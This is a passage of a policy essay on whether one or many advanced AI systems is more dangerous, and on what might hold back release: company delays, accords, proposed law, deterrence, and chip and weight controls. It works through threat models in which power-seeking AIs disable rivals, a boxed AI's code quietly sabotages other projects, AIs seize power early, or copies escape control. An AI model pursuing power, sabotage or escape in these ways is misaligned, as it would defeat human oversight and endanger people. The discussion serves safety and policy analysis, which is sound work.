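Capable systems can still spread in other ways when a developer keeps its system secret and contained. Hardware and methods continue to improve for everyone, and rivals who were already close build comparable systems independently, as OpenAI did 16 days after the Mythos announcement. One of those rivals may then publish its weights. The developer's staff can use the system to build successors without selling access to it. A thief can steal the weights even if the company has no customers, and the company may have spent less on security if nobody outside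 knows the system exists. So secrecy and containment together slow the spread, but they can stop it only if nobody else is able and willing to build the same thing.

Sotala similarly suggested in 2016 that successful containment might lead to more AIs, because the first ones would stay in their boxes while other projects caught up. An uncontained system might have dominated its rivals before they were finished. Sotala expected the number of systems to stay small for a while if the decisive idea was hard to find, if few organisations could afford the hardware, or if regulation allowed only a few to build them. An AI that improved fast enough to overtake all others within months could also remain the only one.

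The events of 2026 suggest that the key idea is not hard to find, at least for hacking, since two companies had it in the same month and a third published something close to it in the summer. Hardware is still a barrier, but it limits the number of instances more than the number of models. Epoch AI estimated that Huawei's AI data centre at Horinger, in Inner Mongolia, has 7% of the computing capacity of SpaceX's, the world's largest. If the larger one could run 150,000 instances of a model, the smaller one could run about 10,500.

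## One system or many, and which is more dangerous

### What could keep the number small

Sotala thought a hard-to-find idea might keep the number of systems small, but wondered how often one developer had kept such a lead outside a niche field. Anthropic's Mythos offers a partial test. thezvi's *Claude Mythos #3* quotes the company as crediting the model's gains to human research whose details it would not publish. In hacking, that secret gave Anthropic only a very short lead. According to Axios' *OpenAI isn't far behind Mythos' hacking powers* (2026), Mythos completed a simulated 32-step attack on a company's network in three of ten attempts, and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 completed it in two of ten.

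The secret may have helped Mythos more in areas other than hacking. Buntz (2026), in *How OpenAI's recently released GPT-5.5 stacks up with Anthropic's gated Claude Mythos*, compared published scores on nine benchmarks and found Mythos ahead on six. On one programming test, Mythos scored 77.8% and GPT-5.5 scored 58.6%, though differences in testing make such comparisons imprecise. Hacking may be easier to match because, according to AISI's analysis in The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests*, it increasingly comes as a by-product of general progress in programming and autonomy. A rival can therefore develop similar hacking ability without discovering Anthropic's idea.

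Sotala's point about scarce hardware draws on Nick Bostrom's work on openness in AI research. If everyone knows the same methods, hardware determines how many can use them. R&D World's *Claude Mythos leads 17 of 18 benchmarks Anthropic measured* suggested that a computing shortage probably influenced Anthropic's decision to restrict the model. But the day after that announcement, Meta released Muse Spark, which ranked just behind the public models of Google, OpenAI and Anthropic on one index of general ability, so at least four companies had enough hardware to compete.

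Hardware also limits followers less than leaders, because matching a leading model half a year later takes much less computation. Epoch AI estimates that xAI used 5 × 10^26 operations to train Grok 4, released in July 2025. Moonshot AI used about 5.8 × 10^24, one eighty-sixth as many, to train Kimi K2.5, released the following January. The two models score about the same on Epoch AI's index. The figure for Grok 4 is speculative, but even if it is ten times too high, Moonshot used only about a ninth as much computation as xAI.

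Sotala cites the writer Gwern Branwen's suggestion that governments could limit who builds advanced AI by regulating the few factories that make the chips. The US order of June 2026 was much narrower, because it left Anthropic and its rivals free to build more models.

Sotala also thought one AI might overtake all the others within months. With some rivals now only weeks behind, an AI would have to do this even faster. The doubling in pace that METR estimated at Anthropic is far too small for that, but we can infer little from it about a system that could do all the research by itself. Speed is therefore the hardest of the four conditions to rule out.

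### How containment gives rivals time

A model by the philosophers Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein helps show how much it matters if rivals catch up while the first system is contained. They ask how many superintelligences to expect if someone builds at least one AI that plans strategically and seeks power. They assume that the first such AI will try to disable its rivals permanently as soon as it is free and able to, and that the second will try to protect itself.

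Let *A* be the time it takes to prepare an attack, *D* the time it takes to prepare a defence, and *L* the lag between the first AI and the second. The first AI ends up alone if

*A* < *L* + *D*.

If an attack takes about six days, a defence three, and the lag is 60 days, the first AI almost certainly wins. If an attack takes about 30 days and the lag is only 15, its chance of winning falls to about 0.3%. In another example, the lag is probably months while attacks and defences take days, and the chance of a single survivor is at least 92%.

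Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein don't include containment as a separate variable, but it is easy to add. If the first developer keeps its system boxed for a time *C*, the system can't start preparing its attack until then, and the condition becomes *A* + *C* < *L* + *D*. In the example with a 60-day lag, the first system ends up alone only if the box holds it for less than 57 days. If the box holds for longer than 60 days and a less careful second developer doesn't use one, the second system gets free first and becomes the likely attacker.

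Development time doesn't matter in the model because it is the same for both systems. This seems to contradict Sotala's view that fast progress favours a single AI, but more capable systems would presumably also attack and defend faster, while the lag between companies stayed the same. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein give an example in which an attack takes 100 units of time, a defence takes 50, and the lag is 51. The second AI needs 101 units to defend itself, including the lag, so the first AI narrowly wins. If scarce resources make attack and defence take 50% longer, the attack takes 150 units and the second AI needs only 126, so both survive. Speeding up both attack and defence would instead favour the first AI.

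Some of the model's assumptions are harsh. An attack always succeeds against an undefended rival and never against a defended one, and the AIs can't bargain. Nobody knows how long it would take to disable every rival permanently, including copies and backups in other countries. If it took months, several systems would usually survive, given the lags seen in 2026.

### Using a contained system in private

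An owner could also use a contained system to prevent others from catching up. Sotala imagines Google taking strategic advice from an AI that never leaves its box. Google follows the advice and grows more powerful, while code written by the AI quietly sabotages other AI projects, until Google dominates the world. Google would then have gained a decisive strategic advantage without the AI escaping or being released to the public.

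A private system can also improve while rivals are copying an earlier version. AISI tested a newer version of Mythos Preview that completed the 32-step attack in six of ten attempts, twice GPT-5.5's rate in the same round of tests. It also completed a second simulated attack that no model had finished before. AISI noted that gains like these don't always require a new release, so outsiders who judge the leader by its last published results may underestimate its lead.

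Still, a company with a better model would be a long way from dominating the world. In *A polycrisis threat model for AI*, Bales (2025) points out that human civilisation has always had several centres of power. Even after the Cold War, other nations and corporations could act as checks on the United States. He assumes this will continue and doesn't try to prove it. But a company that wanted to dominate would have to overcome armies and governments as well as other AI companies, while depending on outsiders for chips and electricity. A government that already has an army seems a more plausible candidate.

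A smaller lead could also be terrible. Sotala uses "major strategic advantage" for enough power to cause a global catastrophe, which he takes to mean at least ten million deaths. A system might have that much power even if its developer keeps it from dominating the world.

### Twenty chances to fail

Sotala argued that the more AI projects there are, the more likely containment is to fail in at least one, even if none of them is careless. If each of 20 independent projects has a 2% chance of a containment failure, the chance of at least one failure is 1 − 0.98^20, or about 33%.

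Twenty projects are not necessarily more dangerous than one, because if one system escapes, people can use the 19 others of similar ability to find it and repair the damage. On average, 20 projects produce 20 times as many failures as one, so they do less expected harm only if each failure does less than a twentieth of the damage it would do if there were only one project. That is plausible for a break-in at a company, but not for a disaster that kills everyone, because the other 19 systems would be no use afterwards.

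Systems can also cause harm by interacting, even if each works as its designers intended. Sotala cites Bostrom's example of the Flash Crash of 2010, when fairly simple trading programs reacted to one another and share prices briefly collapsed. Programs that plan and adapt to each other would be harder to predict. Bales suggests that harms from AI such as cyberattacks, disinformation and job losses might together do much more damage than the sum of their separate effects. He argues only that this is plausible enough to investigate, and he deliberately concentrates on ways things could go wrong.

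### AIs that fear each other

An AI with hostile aims might wait until it is strong enough to succeed, but rivals give it a reason to act early. Suppose it has a 10% chance of seizing power today and would have a 50% chance in a year, but a rival has a 90% chance of moving before then. Waiting then gives it only a 5% chance, so it does better to act now. Sotala describes a world in which many moderately capable AIs reason this way and do catastrophic damage before people contain them.

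Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein expect rivals to do more to discourage conflict. An AI has to defeat all its rivals to end up alone. If it has an independent 80% chance against each of five rivals, it has only a 33% chance of defeating all five. An AI that isn't sure it is in the lead also has to consider that someone else might attack while it prepares its own attack, which makes defence more attractive.

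Having more rivals makes an AI less likely to win total victory, but Sotala notes that an AI might want only enough independence to protect itself from stronger AIs, which wouldn't require defeating everyone. A world with many hostile AIs might therefore see fewer takeovers and more failed attempts. Failed attempts could kill a great many people, though they would also warn the survivors while there was still time to respond.

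### Safety in numbers

Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein tentatively conclude that several superintelligences would be safer than one. They imagine that each new AI has a 10% chance of sharing humanity's values. If only one survives, people have a 10% chance of a good outcome, whereas in a large surviving population, about a tenth of the AIs will be on humanity's side. Even if most AIs are indifferent to people, humans might keep some influence by joining coalitions, as small countries do.

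How much this helps depends on how many friendly systems people need. With 20 independent AIs, the chance that at least one is friendly is 88%, but one friendly AI among 19 others may not be able to protect anybody. The chance of at least three is 32%, of at least four 13%, and of at least five 4%. In this example, 20 AIs are slightly safer than one if four friendly AIs are enough, but more dangerous if people need five.

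These figures also leave out wars between AIs. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein accept that people could become casualties of such wars, and that frequent or lasting conflict could make a single AI less risky than many. Sotala was more sceptical that people could play superintelligent AIs against each other, and thought the AIs were more likely to play people against each other. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein also warn against starting more AI projects for the sake of safety, because this would make it harder for humanity to agree not to build power-seeking AIs.

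A better argument for having several systems, at least for now, is that no single owner should decide who gets protection. The US government had access to Mythos before the public launch, according to South China Morning Post's *Anthropic opens powerful Mythos AI model to public* (2026). But Buntz cites a New York Times report that the European Commission had met Anthropic at least three times without getting access. If Anthropic had remained the only developer with such a model, European officials would have had no other developer to ask.

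Giving attackers and defenders the same tools doesn't necessarily make them evenly matched, though. If a program has 100 flaws and each side finds one at random, there is a 99% chance that the defender repairs a different flaw from the one the attacker found, which leaves the attacker a way in. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein conclude that small investments in security tend to favour attackers, and that defenders catch up only when they can find and repair most or all of the flaws. Wide access therefore helps defenders most if they have had time to make repairs first.

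### When systems make the same mistakes

These arguments for and against having many systems mostly treat the systems as independent. If 20 developers use copies of one model, either all the copies share humanity's values or none do. If the model has a 10% chance of sharing those values, the chance that at least one copy does is also 10%, however many copies there are. The table shows how the same assumption affects the result for 20 projects that each have a 2% chance of failure.

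| | Independent failures | One flaw shared by all |
|---|---|---|
| Average number of failures | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| Chance of at least one failure | 33% | 2% |
| Chance that all 20 fail | Practically zero | 2% |

A shared flaw makes it less likely that anything goes wrong, but if something does, no working system is left to help.

Running more copies of a model gives a shared flaw more opportunities to do harm without adding independent checks to catch it. The copies don't all do the same thing at the same moment, because they work on different tasks. Suppose a flaw affects one task in 1,000. One copy doing one task has a 0.1% chance of encountering it, but if 1,000 copies do one task each, the chance that at least one encounters it is 63%. If the operators then ask the other 999 to check the result, those copies may well miss the problem because they have the same flaw.

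Recent studies suggest that using different models from different companies reduces shared errors less than one might hope. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the answers of more than 350 models. On one set of multiple-choice questions, two models that were both wrong chose the same wrong answer about 60% of the time, compared with 33% for random choice. Errors were more alike among models from the same company, and also among more accurate models, even when they came from different companies. Shared errors also make one AI less reliable as a check on another. When a model marked other models' answers, it tended to overrate models less accurate than itself, because it accepted wrong answers that it would have given too.

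*The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) found an even stronger overlap in forecasting. On 568 questions, the errors of models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google had an average correlation of 0.77, where 0 would mean that the errors were unrelated and 1 that they moved together perfectly. The paper puts the usual figure for human forecasters at 0.1 to 0.3. If *N* forecasters are equally good and their errors have a correlation of *r*, averaging their forecasts is as useful as averaging

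*N* / (1 + (*N* − 1)*r*)

independent ones. At 0.77, three models are worth about 1.2 independent models, and even an unlimited number would be worth only 1.3. At a correlation of 0.2, an unlimited number of people would be worth five.

The comparison probably overstates how much models think alike. When something surprising happens, every sensible forecaster is wrong in the same direction, so good forecasters' errors overlap even if they reason independently. The human figure also comes from other research, which may have used different questions.

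Programming offers a cleaner test because a program's output is either right or wrong. Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026), in *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, repeated a well-known 1986 experiment in which 27 people each independently wrote a version of the same missile-defence program. In the repeat, AI agents wrote 48 versions, and the researchers ran each one on a million test cases. At least two versions failed together in 429 cases, compared with about 115 expected if the failures had been independent. The human programmers' versions had also failed together more often than chance would predict. Ron and colleagues traced many of the shared failures to difficult or ambiguous parts of the instructions, which a wider choice of models wouldn't fix.

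Combining different versions still helped a good deal. When Ron and colleagues took three versions at a time and used the majority's answer, the average number of failures per million fell from 387 to 131, and about two thirds of the trios never failed at all. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) describes a less encouraging result from a study by Nogueira and colleagues of 12 models on 224 problems, in which a majority vote among five programs achieved less than half of the improvement that independent failures would have allowed. Drexler's plan to have different AIs check each other therefore looks worthwhile, but much weaker than a calculation that assumes independence would suggest. The failures in these studies were also accidental, rather than deliberate attempts to get a mistake past the other programs.

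### Many agents in one market

In *Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems*, Ross, So and colleagues (2026) studied what similar models do when they act together. They first gave seven models the same 64 trading situations and removed the part of each decision that responded to the gap between price and true value. What remained was more alike among more capable models, and sharing a developer made no significant difference. Because of this overlap, averaging the decisions of any number of such models could remove only about half of a single model's random variation.

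Ross and colleagues then simulated markets in which copies of one model traded alongside random traders. When the models had accurate information, prices followed the true value more closely as more of them took part. The researchers also tested the effect of giving every model the same false commentary, which put the asset's value 25–30% below the displayed value. With only AI traders in the market, the average pricing error was five to seven times the baseline. The commentary included an instruction to trade on the lower figure, so the experiment partly tested whether the models would follow bad instructions. Even so, the error grew as more models took part, because they all made the same mistake.

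The *International AI Safety Report 2026* warns that real organisations already rely on a few models, mostly American and Chinese, for applications in healthcare, finance and education, so a single fault could affect all of these at once. Hedden and Raghavan (2026) argue in *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics* that people worry too much about using one algorithm for every decision of a certain type, because common objections fail and the remaining ones aren't decisive. The first result from the simulated markets partly supports them, since agreement is useful when the shared judgement is right. But they are writing about decisions such as hiring and lending, where officials can correct a bad algorithm after it makes mistakes. If every copy of a model escaped its operators' control at once, there might be nobody able to correct it.

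Whether one system or many is more dangerous depends mostly on whether people could recover from the first serious failure. They recovered from the break-in at Hugging Face, and while failures remain on that scale, several different systems under different owners seem safer than one, because if one fails, the others can help people detect the failure and repair the damage. If people might not recover from even one escape, each additional project mainly adds another chance of an escape. A few well-guarded projects would then be safer than many, but their owners would hold a great deal of power over everyone else.

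## What could hold release back

Some companies have held back systems that were ready to sell, despite the incentive to release them. OpenAI halted the rollout of GPT-6.1 Astra on 28 September 2026 after its own researchers raised safety concerns, according to KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model*. Dario Amodei says Anthropic had earlier held Mythos back from February to June. The claim that incentives always lead to release can survive these cases only if it is weakened to say that owners sometimes wait, but never long enough to matter.

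An owner who cares only about money releases a system when the gain exceeds the owner's share of the expected harm. A restraint can reduce the gain, as when good staff refuse to join a careless company, or increase the owner's share of the harm, as liability does. It can also make rivals wait, so that the owner loses less by waiting, or make the system physically hard to copy. A company that simply waits changes none of these things. It accepts a loss, and the size of that loss affects how long it will keep waiting.

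### One company slows down

In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (30 November 2026), Amodei proposed a law for the leading developers and described what Anthropic was already doing without one. Anthropic had delayed pretraining, the long first stage of training, for its next model from November to January. It had paused the general release of new frontier models until it got better at detecting misuse. It would also wait 14 days after training any model that advances the frontier before using it to make later models more capable, though safety research could start at once.

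Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera* reported that Anthropic had moved dozens of technical staff to safety and security work, with more than 100 to follow, and had found and fixed over 18,000 internal security problems. Amodei called the measures experiments and did not promise to make them permanent. He said no incident had prompted the training delay, which may last longer than six weeks.

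The six-week training delay may do little to slow AI progress. In *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, Lifland (2026) estimated for the AI Futures Project, a nonprofit that forecasts AI development, that the delay postpones dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days. Lifland thought this figure slightly too low. The estimate is small because Anthropic's other research continues during the delay.

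Amodei called the same delay "very substantial" in a race where American developers are rarely more than a few months apart, according to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026). Both assessments could be right if he meant the commercial cost, since a product can arrive six weeks late even though the research behind it has hardly slowed. The delay is also meant to improve security, which makes the weights harder to steal however soon the next model arrives.

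The 14-day wait would have a larger effect if Anthropic kept it up while AI took over AI research. Lifland expects it would then delay full automation of that research by about two weeks, and automation of nearly all white-collar work by about four weeks. Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, found that a 14-day wait would delay superintelligence by 37 days. They used the AI Futures Project's own model, so their result doesn't independently confirm Lifland's. The effect is limited in both cases because researchers can keep using the previous model, which is only slightly worse.

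These delays are much shorter than Amodei wanted. In September, he argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) for slowing down enough that risk prevention could keep up. The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development* quotes his view that "even an extra year or two" could greatly reduce the risk. The 126 days that Gould and Bostock expect from a 60-day wait is about a third of a year. Häggström found the 14-day offer so inadequate that it nearly left him speechless, as he wrote in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (2026). If six more generations of models separate today's from truly dangerous ones, six 14-day waits add up to 84 days.

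Outsiders also can't check the training delay because, as Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* pointed out, nobody outside Anthropic saw the original start date or will see the new one. The article still argued that Anthropic had moved something, because the company had told investors in October that it was delaying a training run by more than a month, and a false statement in a share prospectus carries legal risk. Anthropic's shares rose about 7% on the morning of the announcement. Index funds had to buy the stock by the end of that day, which may explain much of the rise, but investors evidently didn't see a six-week delay as a heavy loss.

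Amodei thinks restraint can even benefit a company. When recruits choose Anthropic for some responsible practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down, and he says those companies then become much more interested in the practice. A company would therefore gain less from being careless. Alberto reported in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* that OpenAI made a similar commitment after Anthropic agreed to let outside evaluators work inside the company.

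But evaluators cost a company much less than a delay does, and companies have only partly kept even that commitment. thezvi writes in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that they have not given evaluators all the access an employee would have, partly to protect trade secrets. Companies seem less likely to copy a rival's delay than its use of evaluators. Google released four Gemini 4 models between mid-October and 18 November, while Anthropic was postponing its next training run.

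Some critics deny that a company can both lead the race and restrain it. On 18 November the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit that Dan Hendrycks directs, organised a statement calling Anthropic "not a safe AI company" because it warns against self-improving AI while racing to build it first. The organisers also noted that Anthropic had dropped its promise to pause in February. The Next Web's *Nobel and Turing winners sign statement calling Anthropic unsafe before IPO* (2026) reported that the signers ranged from safety researchers to people who want faster development. The organisers counted more than 1,000 signatures by 24 November.

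A slight delay by the leader wouldn't address the statement, which came 12 days before Amodei's essay, because the leader would still be racing. Amodei accepts that being ahead speeds up the whole field, but argues that the leader also has the most influence on how other companies behave. That is plausible for hiring and testing, but there is little evidence that it makes rivals slow down.

### Limits that every developer accepts

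A company that delays a release alone helps its rivals, but if three competing companies each wait six weeks, the leader still leads and none of them loses customers to the others. Some people inside the industry have asked for something like this. In July, a week after OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face break-in, more than 1,100 AI company employees signed the open letter *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). It asked the US government to back an international effort on tools to "deliberately pace" automated AI development. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, has proposed common limits.

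Alberto reported that the heads of OpenAI, xAI and Google DeepMind also supported Amodei's September call to slow down. But competition law restricts agreements between rival companies, and an agreement to delay products could look like a cartel. Amodei acknowledged that some useful forms of coordination are "legally challenging, and will require government support".

The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which President Trump and six technology executives signed on 29 September, provided some of that support. "Super intelligence" is the administration's new name for AI in general. IANS's *Trump, tech giants sign ‘super intelligence’ accord* describes four layers of control. Each company monitors its models during training and use, has an internal team check that the monitoring works, hires an outside auditor, and makes a committee of independent directors responsible for fixing any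 problems found. Reuters' *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026) reported in December that the companies had until the end of the month to set up the teams and hire the auditors. Minimum standards for internal controls were due by 31 January 2027.

Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord* reports that Trump called the accord "morally binding", but that it is not legally enforceable. The heads of Microsoft and AMD attended the meeting and did not sign. Business Standard's *US AI accord* noted that the accord sets up no common auditor or single testing method. A company could therefore hire a lenient auditor, and its own board would still make the final decision. The accord may give directors better information about the danger of a release, but it does not reduce what the company gains from releasing.

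Amodei's proposed law would go further. Developers would have to assess the risks of each frontier model before training it or using it internally, and government agencies or licensed testers would examine the model. The government could block a release, a training run or internal use that posed an unacceptable risk. Developers would have to wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a significantly more capable model to help build its successors. These rules would apply to every leading developer in the country, so none would lose ground to a domestic rival by obeying them.

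### Teeth and capture

Rules deter companies only if the expected penalty for breaking them exceeds the gain. Suppose a company could make $4 billion by ignoring a waiting period, and inspectors would catch it one time in five. The fine would have to exceed $20 billion. If evaluators working inside the company would catch it four times in five, a fine of just over $5 billion would be enough.

Voluntary disclosure is a poor substitute for inspectors. KTVU reported that Google's Gemini hacked into three companies during a test in May, and that Google disclosed this only in September, after the *Wall Street Journal* asked about it. thezvi worries that risk reports and audits would also lack "teeth", because a company could choose to satisfy only the letter of the rules. He says Anthropic has already written one safety framework to comply with a California law while keeping another for its own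 decisions.

Liability can supply some of the missing penalty, and Amodei wants any new law to leave it intact, so that compliance would not protect a careless company from lawsuits. He and thezvi agree that liability alone is not enough. As the earlier arithmetic showed, a company can't pay for a catastrophe larger than its own value. A regulator's power to block a release doesn't depend on whether the company could pay for the damage.

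Another objection is that the leading companies would benefit from the rules. David Sacks, an adviser to Trump, called Amodei's November plan "regulatory capture", according to Axios' *AI leaders beg* (2026). Brivael Le Pogam, a co-founder of an AI video company, argued that regulation for firms with large legal teams lets those firms write the rules and keep out newcomers. He also complained that Amodei, despite saying much about controlling AI, didn't address how to control the officials who would have the power to switch it off.

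The capture objection is stronger against some parts of the plan than others. A $50 million audit would cost Anthropic less than 0.3% of one quarter's revenue but could put a start-up out of business. Amodei would exempt smaller companies, though a start-up would lose the exemption just as it became a serious competitor. A waiting period would most affect whichever company has the best new model and give the others time to catch up, so it would be a poor way to protect Anthropic's lead.

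Others think the plan asks for too little. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn* (2026) reported that Representative Greg Casar and Senator Bernie Sanders have a bill to ban AI too powerful for people to control. The AI Futures Project wants to delay superintelligence to 2040, according to Axios' *First look* (2026). Lifland would pause AI research and development as soon as possible, to gain time and to show China that the United States is serious, and then try hard to negotiate a slowdown. If China refused, he would have the United States resume as slowly as it could without losing.

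Amodei calls a pause "both infeasible and undesirable". His reasons are that authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first, that AI will bring great benefits, and that companies can build it safely. The first reason would no longer apply if those states paused too. thezvi wants him to say whether he would support a pause that included everyone.

### If China keeps going

Even if a common American limit held back every company in the country, it could fail if developers elsewhere ignored it. Neither the American nor the Chinese government has shown much interest in a joint limit. Alberto reported that Trump rejected the September proposal, saying "whoever wins AI wins", and that China's *Global Times* described it as an attempt to preserve Washington's dominance. Amodei's plan includes tighter controls on exports to China, so it is hard to present there as a neutral safety measure.

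An American slowdown might shrink the country's lead over China less than people expect. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* estimates that Chinese developers are six to seven months behind, and would be 13 to 14 months behind if they could not follow American work. They train on American models' outputs, adopt methods that American companies have already shown to work, and learn from published research. If American companies held each new model for six months before releasing it, Chinese developers would have to wait about six months longer to learn from it, and the gap between the best American and Chinese models might hardly change.

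This argument depends on how much Chinese progress comes from following, which outsiders can only estimate. It also works better for short delays than long ones, since a follower with nothing left to copy would still advance at its own pace. And delaying the release of models doesn't slow their development. The companies would use more powerful models internally, with all the risks that involves, while the public saw only older ones.

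Lifland instead concludes from the same short lead that an agreement with China is probably necessary. He thinks making superintelligent AI safe would take many years, far longer than any American lead. A six-month lead allows a pause of at most six months, however carefully the government enforces it.

### The cryptographic findings

Governments can also stop a release directly, and by December 2026 the US government was doing so more than most people knew. VandeHei (2026) reported in *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* that Anthropic, OpenAI and to a lesser extent Google had told officials they were making unexpectedly fast progress on mathematics that could help break encryption. They had not broken encryption, but believed they plausibly could with enough computing power. The government asked them to pause this work. One fear was that China might steal the results. VandeHei could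 not establish whether all the companies paused.

The US National Security Agency, which makes and breaks codes for the government, then publicly urged organisations to move faster to newer encryption standards. Anthropic and OpenAI followed on 5 December with a joint statement (2026) reporting that each, while testing unreleased models, had found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. They had restricted access to the findings and were not publishing their methods or the exact timing of the discoveries. The companies said the weaknesses were no immediate threat to the public and did not affect the newer standards. They announced no pause, and argued that slowing legitimate research would not stop adversaries from finding the same weaknesses.

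In this case companies withheld something dangerous and valuable, but restraint was unusually easy because their incentives mostly favoured silence. A company has no lawful way to sell an attack on the encryption its customers use. It would also suffer from the attack, and both companies were hurrying to move their systems to the new standards by the middle of 2027. Restraint will be harder when Anthropic and OpenAI decide whether to sell the models that made the discoveries. They say they are adding safeguards to stop their models from helping to develop such attacks.

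The methods also can't stay secret for long. The weaknesses are in the mathematics and have always existed. Two companies found them separately within months, and anyone with a comparable model could do the same. But the delay is useful because engineers already have a fix in the new standards. Every organisation that adopts them before the methods become public will be less vulnerable, just as programs patched while Anthropic was holding Mythos back were.

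There were other cases besides the cryptographic findings. VandeHei reported that the NSA examines unreleased models more thoroughly than the public knew, and that the administration has rejected or pulled back several of them. This is strong evidence against the claim that pressure to release a model always succeeds, because companies that wanted to release those models apparently did not. Outsiders cannot see which models were stopped or why, so the report is poor evidence that the government decides well. VandeHei approved of the arrangement, but Amodei had asked for a defined process to avoid "arbitrary, secretive judgement calls".

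An agency that breaks codes has its own uses for a system that can find weaknesses in them, so it might keep the system from the public without wanting it contained. Secret review may therefore reduce the number of owners while leaving the agency, the most powerful customer, with full access.

### Deterrence

*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks and colleagues, 2025) proposes that fear of sabotage could restrain states that are not bound by law. If one country came close to building an AI that would let it dominate the others, its rivals would have reason to stop the project, because it could destroy them whether it succeeded or went out of control. They could start with spying and covert cyberattacks on the training run and, as a last resort, bomb the data centre. If every state expects this response, none gains by trying to build such an AI. The paper calls this mutual assured AI malfunction,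 after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction.

Deterrence of this kind leaves a state little to gain from building a dominant system, since rivals will wreck the project. It works without trust or a treaty, but each state has to know roughly how close the others are, and Arnold (2025) argued in *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* that they may not. States can use spies and satellites to count chips and data centres, but a better training method may leave no visible trace. A state could therefore miss a rival's breakthrough, or attack a rival that hasn't made one.

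False alarms could easily outnumber true ones. Suppose there is a 2% chance in a given year that a rival is about to build a dominant system, and that intelligence agencies judge correctly 95% of the time, whether or not the threat is real. In 1,000 such years, they would detect 19 of the 20 real attempts but also raise 49 false alarms. About 72% of their alarms would be false, and acting on one could start a war between nuclear powers.

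Deterrence is also meant to stop a sudden bid for dominance, but most releases in 2026 were gradual and commercial. No state would bomb a data centre because a company had launched a slightly better programming assistant. Once developers have published a model's weights, there is also no single data centre to attack.

Hendrycks and colleagues rely on non-proliferation to keep AI from spreading to terrorists and criminals. They propose that governments track advanced chips the way they track the ingredients of nuclear weapons, protect the weights of the most capable models from theft, and require safeguards against misuse.

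### Chips and weights

Chips are the easiest part of AI to control, because few companies can make the best ones and only one firm, ASML in the Netherlands, makes the most advanced machines for printing their circuits. A government that controls chip exports can restrain a developer that hasn't signed any agreement. Amodei supports three chip-control bills before Congress, according to thezvi. Governments could also require chips to report their location, so that inspectors would notice if a shipment was diverted.

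Chip controls limit who can train a leading model and how many instances each owner can run. They do much less about a model that is already public. They also weaken each year unless officials tighten them, because the cost of reaching a given level of ability falls quickly. The newest abilities stay scarce, but older ones that may already be dangerous become affordable.

Protecting a finished model's weights is meant to keep copies of it from spreading. One method takes advantage of the file's size by limiting how fast data can leave the machines that hold it. A model with a trillion parameters takes up about a terabyte at one byte per parameter. At one megabyte a second, copying out the whole file would take more than 11 days, which gives guards time to notice. Small leaks could still add up, so the guards would have to track the total amount of data that leaves.

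Selling the model to millions of customers makes such a limit harder to keep. The 150,000 instances in the earlier example write 7.7 million tokens a second, or about 31 megabytes of text. A thief who could use a connection that large would need about nine hours to copy the weights. A model that only a few hundred employees use can run on a far narrower connection, so holding back a release also helps a company protect its weights.

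### Uranium and mirror bacteria

In 1963 President Kennedy feared that 15 to 25 countries might have nuclear weapons in the 1970s. More than 60 years later, only nine do. Treaties and alliances helped, and some governments decided they were safer without the bomb. South Africa built six and dismantled them. But physics made these choices much easier to enforce.

A nuclear weapon needs enriched uranium or plutonium, and both are hard to produce. The International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects nuclear sites, treats 25 kilograms of uranium-235 in highly enriched form as roughly enough for one bomb. Less than 1% of natural uranium is uranium-235, so one bomb would take at least 3.5 tonnes of natural uranium, and much more in practice. Processing that much takes a large plant that inspectors can visit and satellites may be able to see. The only plausible buyers are governments and a few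 terrorist groups, so a state can ban the trade without costing any company billions in ordinary sales.

Someone who steals an AI system's weights has the finished system and needs only enough chips to run it. By contrast, when the physicist Klaus Fuchs passed Soviet agents a detailed description of the American plutonium bomb in 1945, the Soviet Union still had to build a reactor and extract its own plutonium, and it did not test a weapon until 1949.

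Bacteria are a closer comparison because, like weights, they can multiply once they exist. In *Confronting risks of mirror life*, Adamala and colleagues (2024) asked scientists not to create mirror bacteria, which would be built from mirror images of the molecules that natural life uses. Immune systems might fail to recognise such bacteria, which could then spread through people, animals and plants. Some of the 38 authors had worked towards mirror life themselves. They stopped before anybody had made a mirror bacterium, so there was nothing to multiply.

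Holding back on mirror bacteria was relatively easy. Making them was probably at least a decade away and would have required large investments, and nobody was selling them or depended on them. The few scientists able to do the work could talk to one another. The case shows that researchers will sometimes abandon an interesting project because of its dangers, but they might not have done so with a product ready and a competitor two weeks behind. The pause on recombinant DNA in the 1970s did affect active research, but it lasted less than a year.

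AI has some of the features that made restraint possible in these cases, but mostly while developers are training a new model:

| | Nuclear weapons | Mirror bacteria | Training a leading AI model | Running published weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scarce ingredients | Enriched uranium or plutonium | Rare skills and synthetic parts | Many advanced chips | Far fewer chips |
| Visible facilities | Often | Rarely | Large data centres | Often none |
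| Few buyers | Yes | No market yet | No, millions want the product | No |
| Easy to copy once made | No | Yes | Yes, if the weights get out | Yes |

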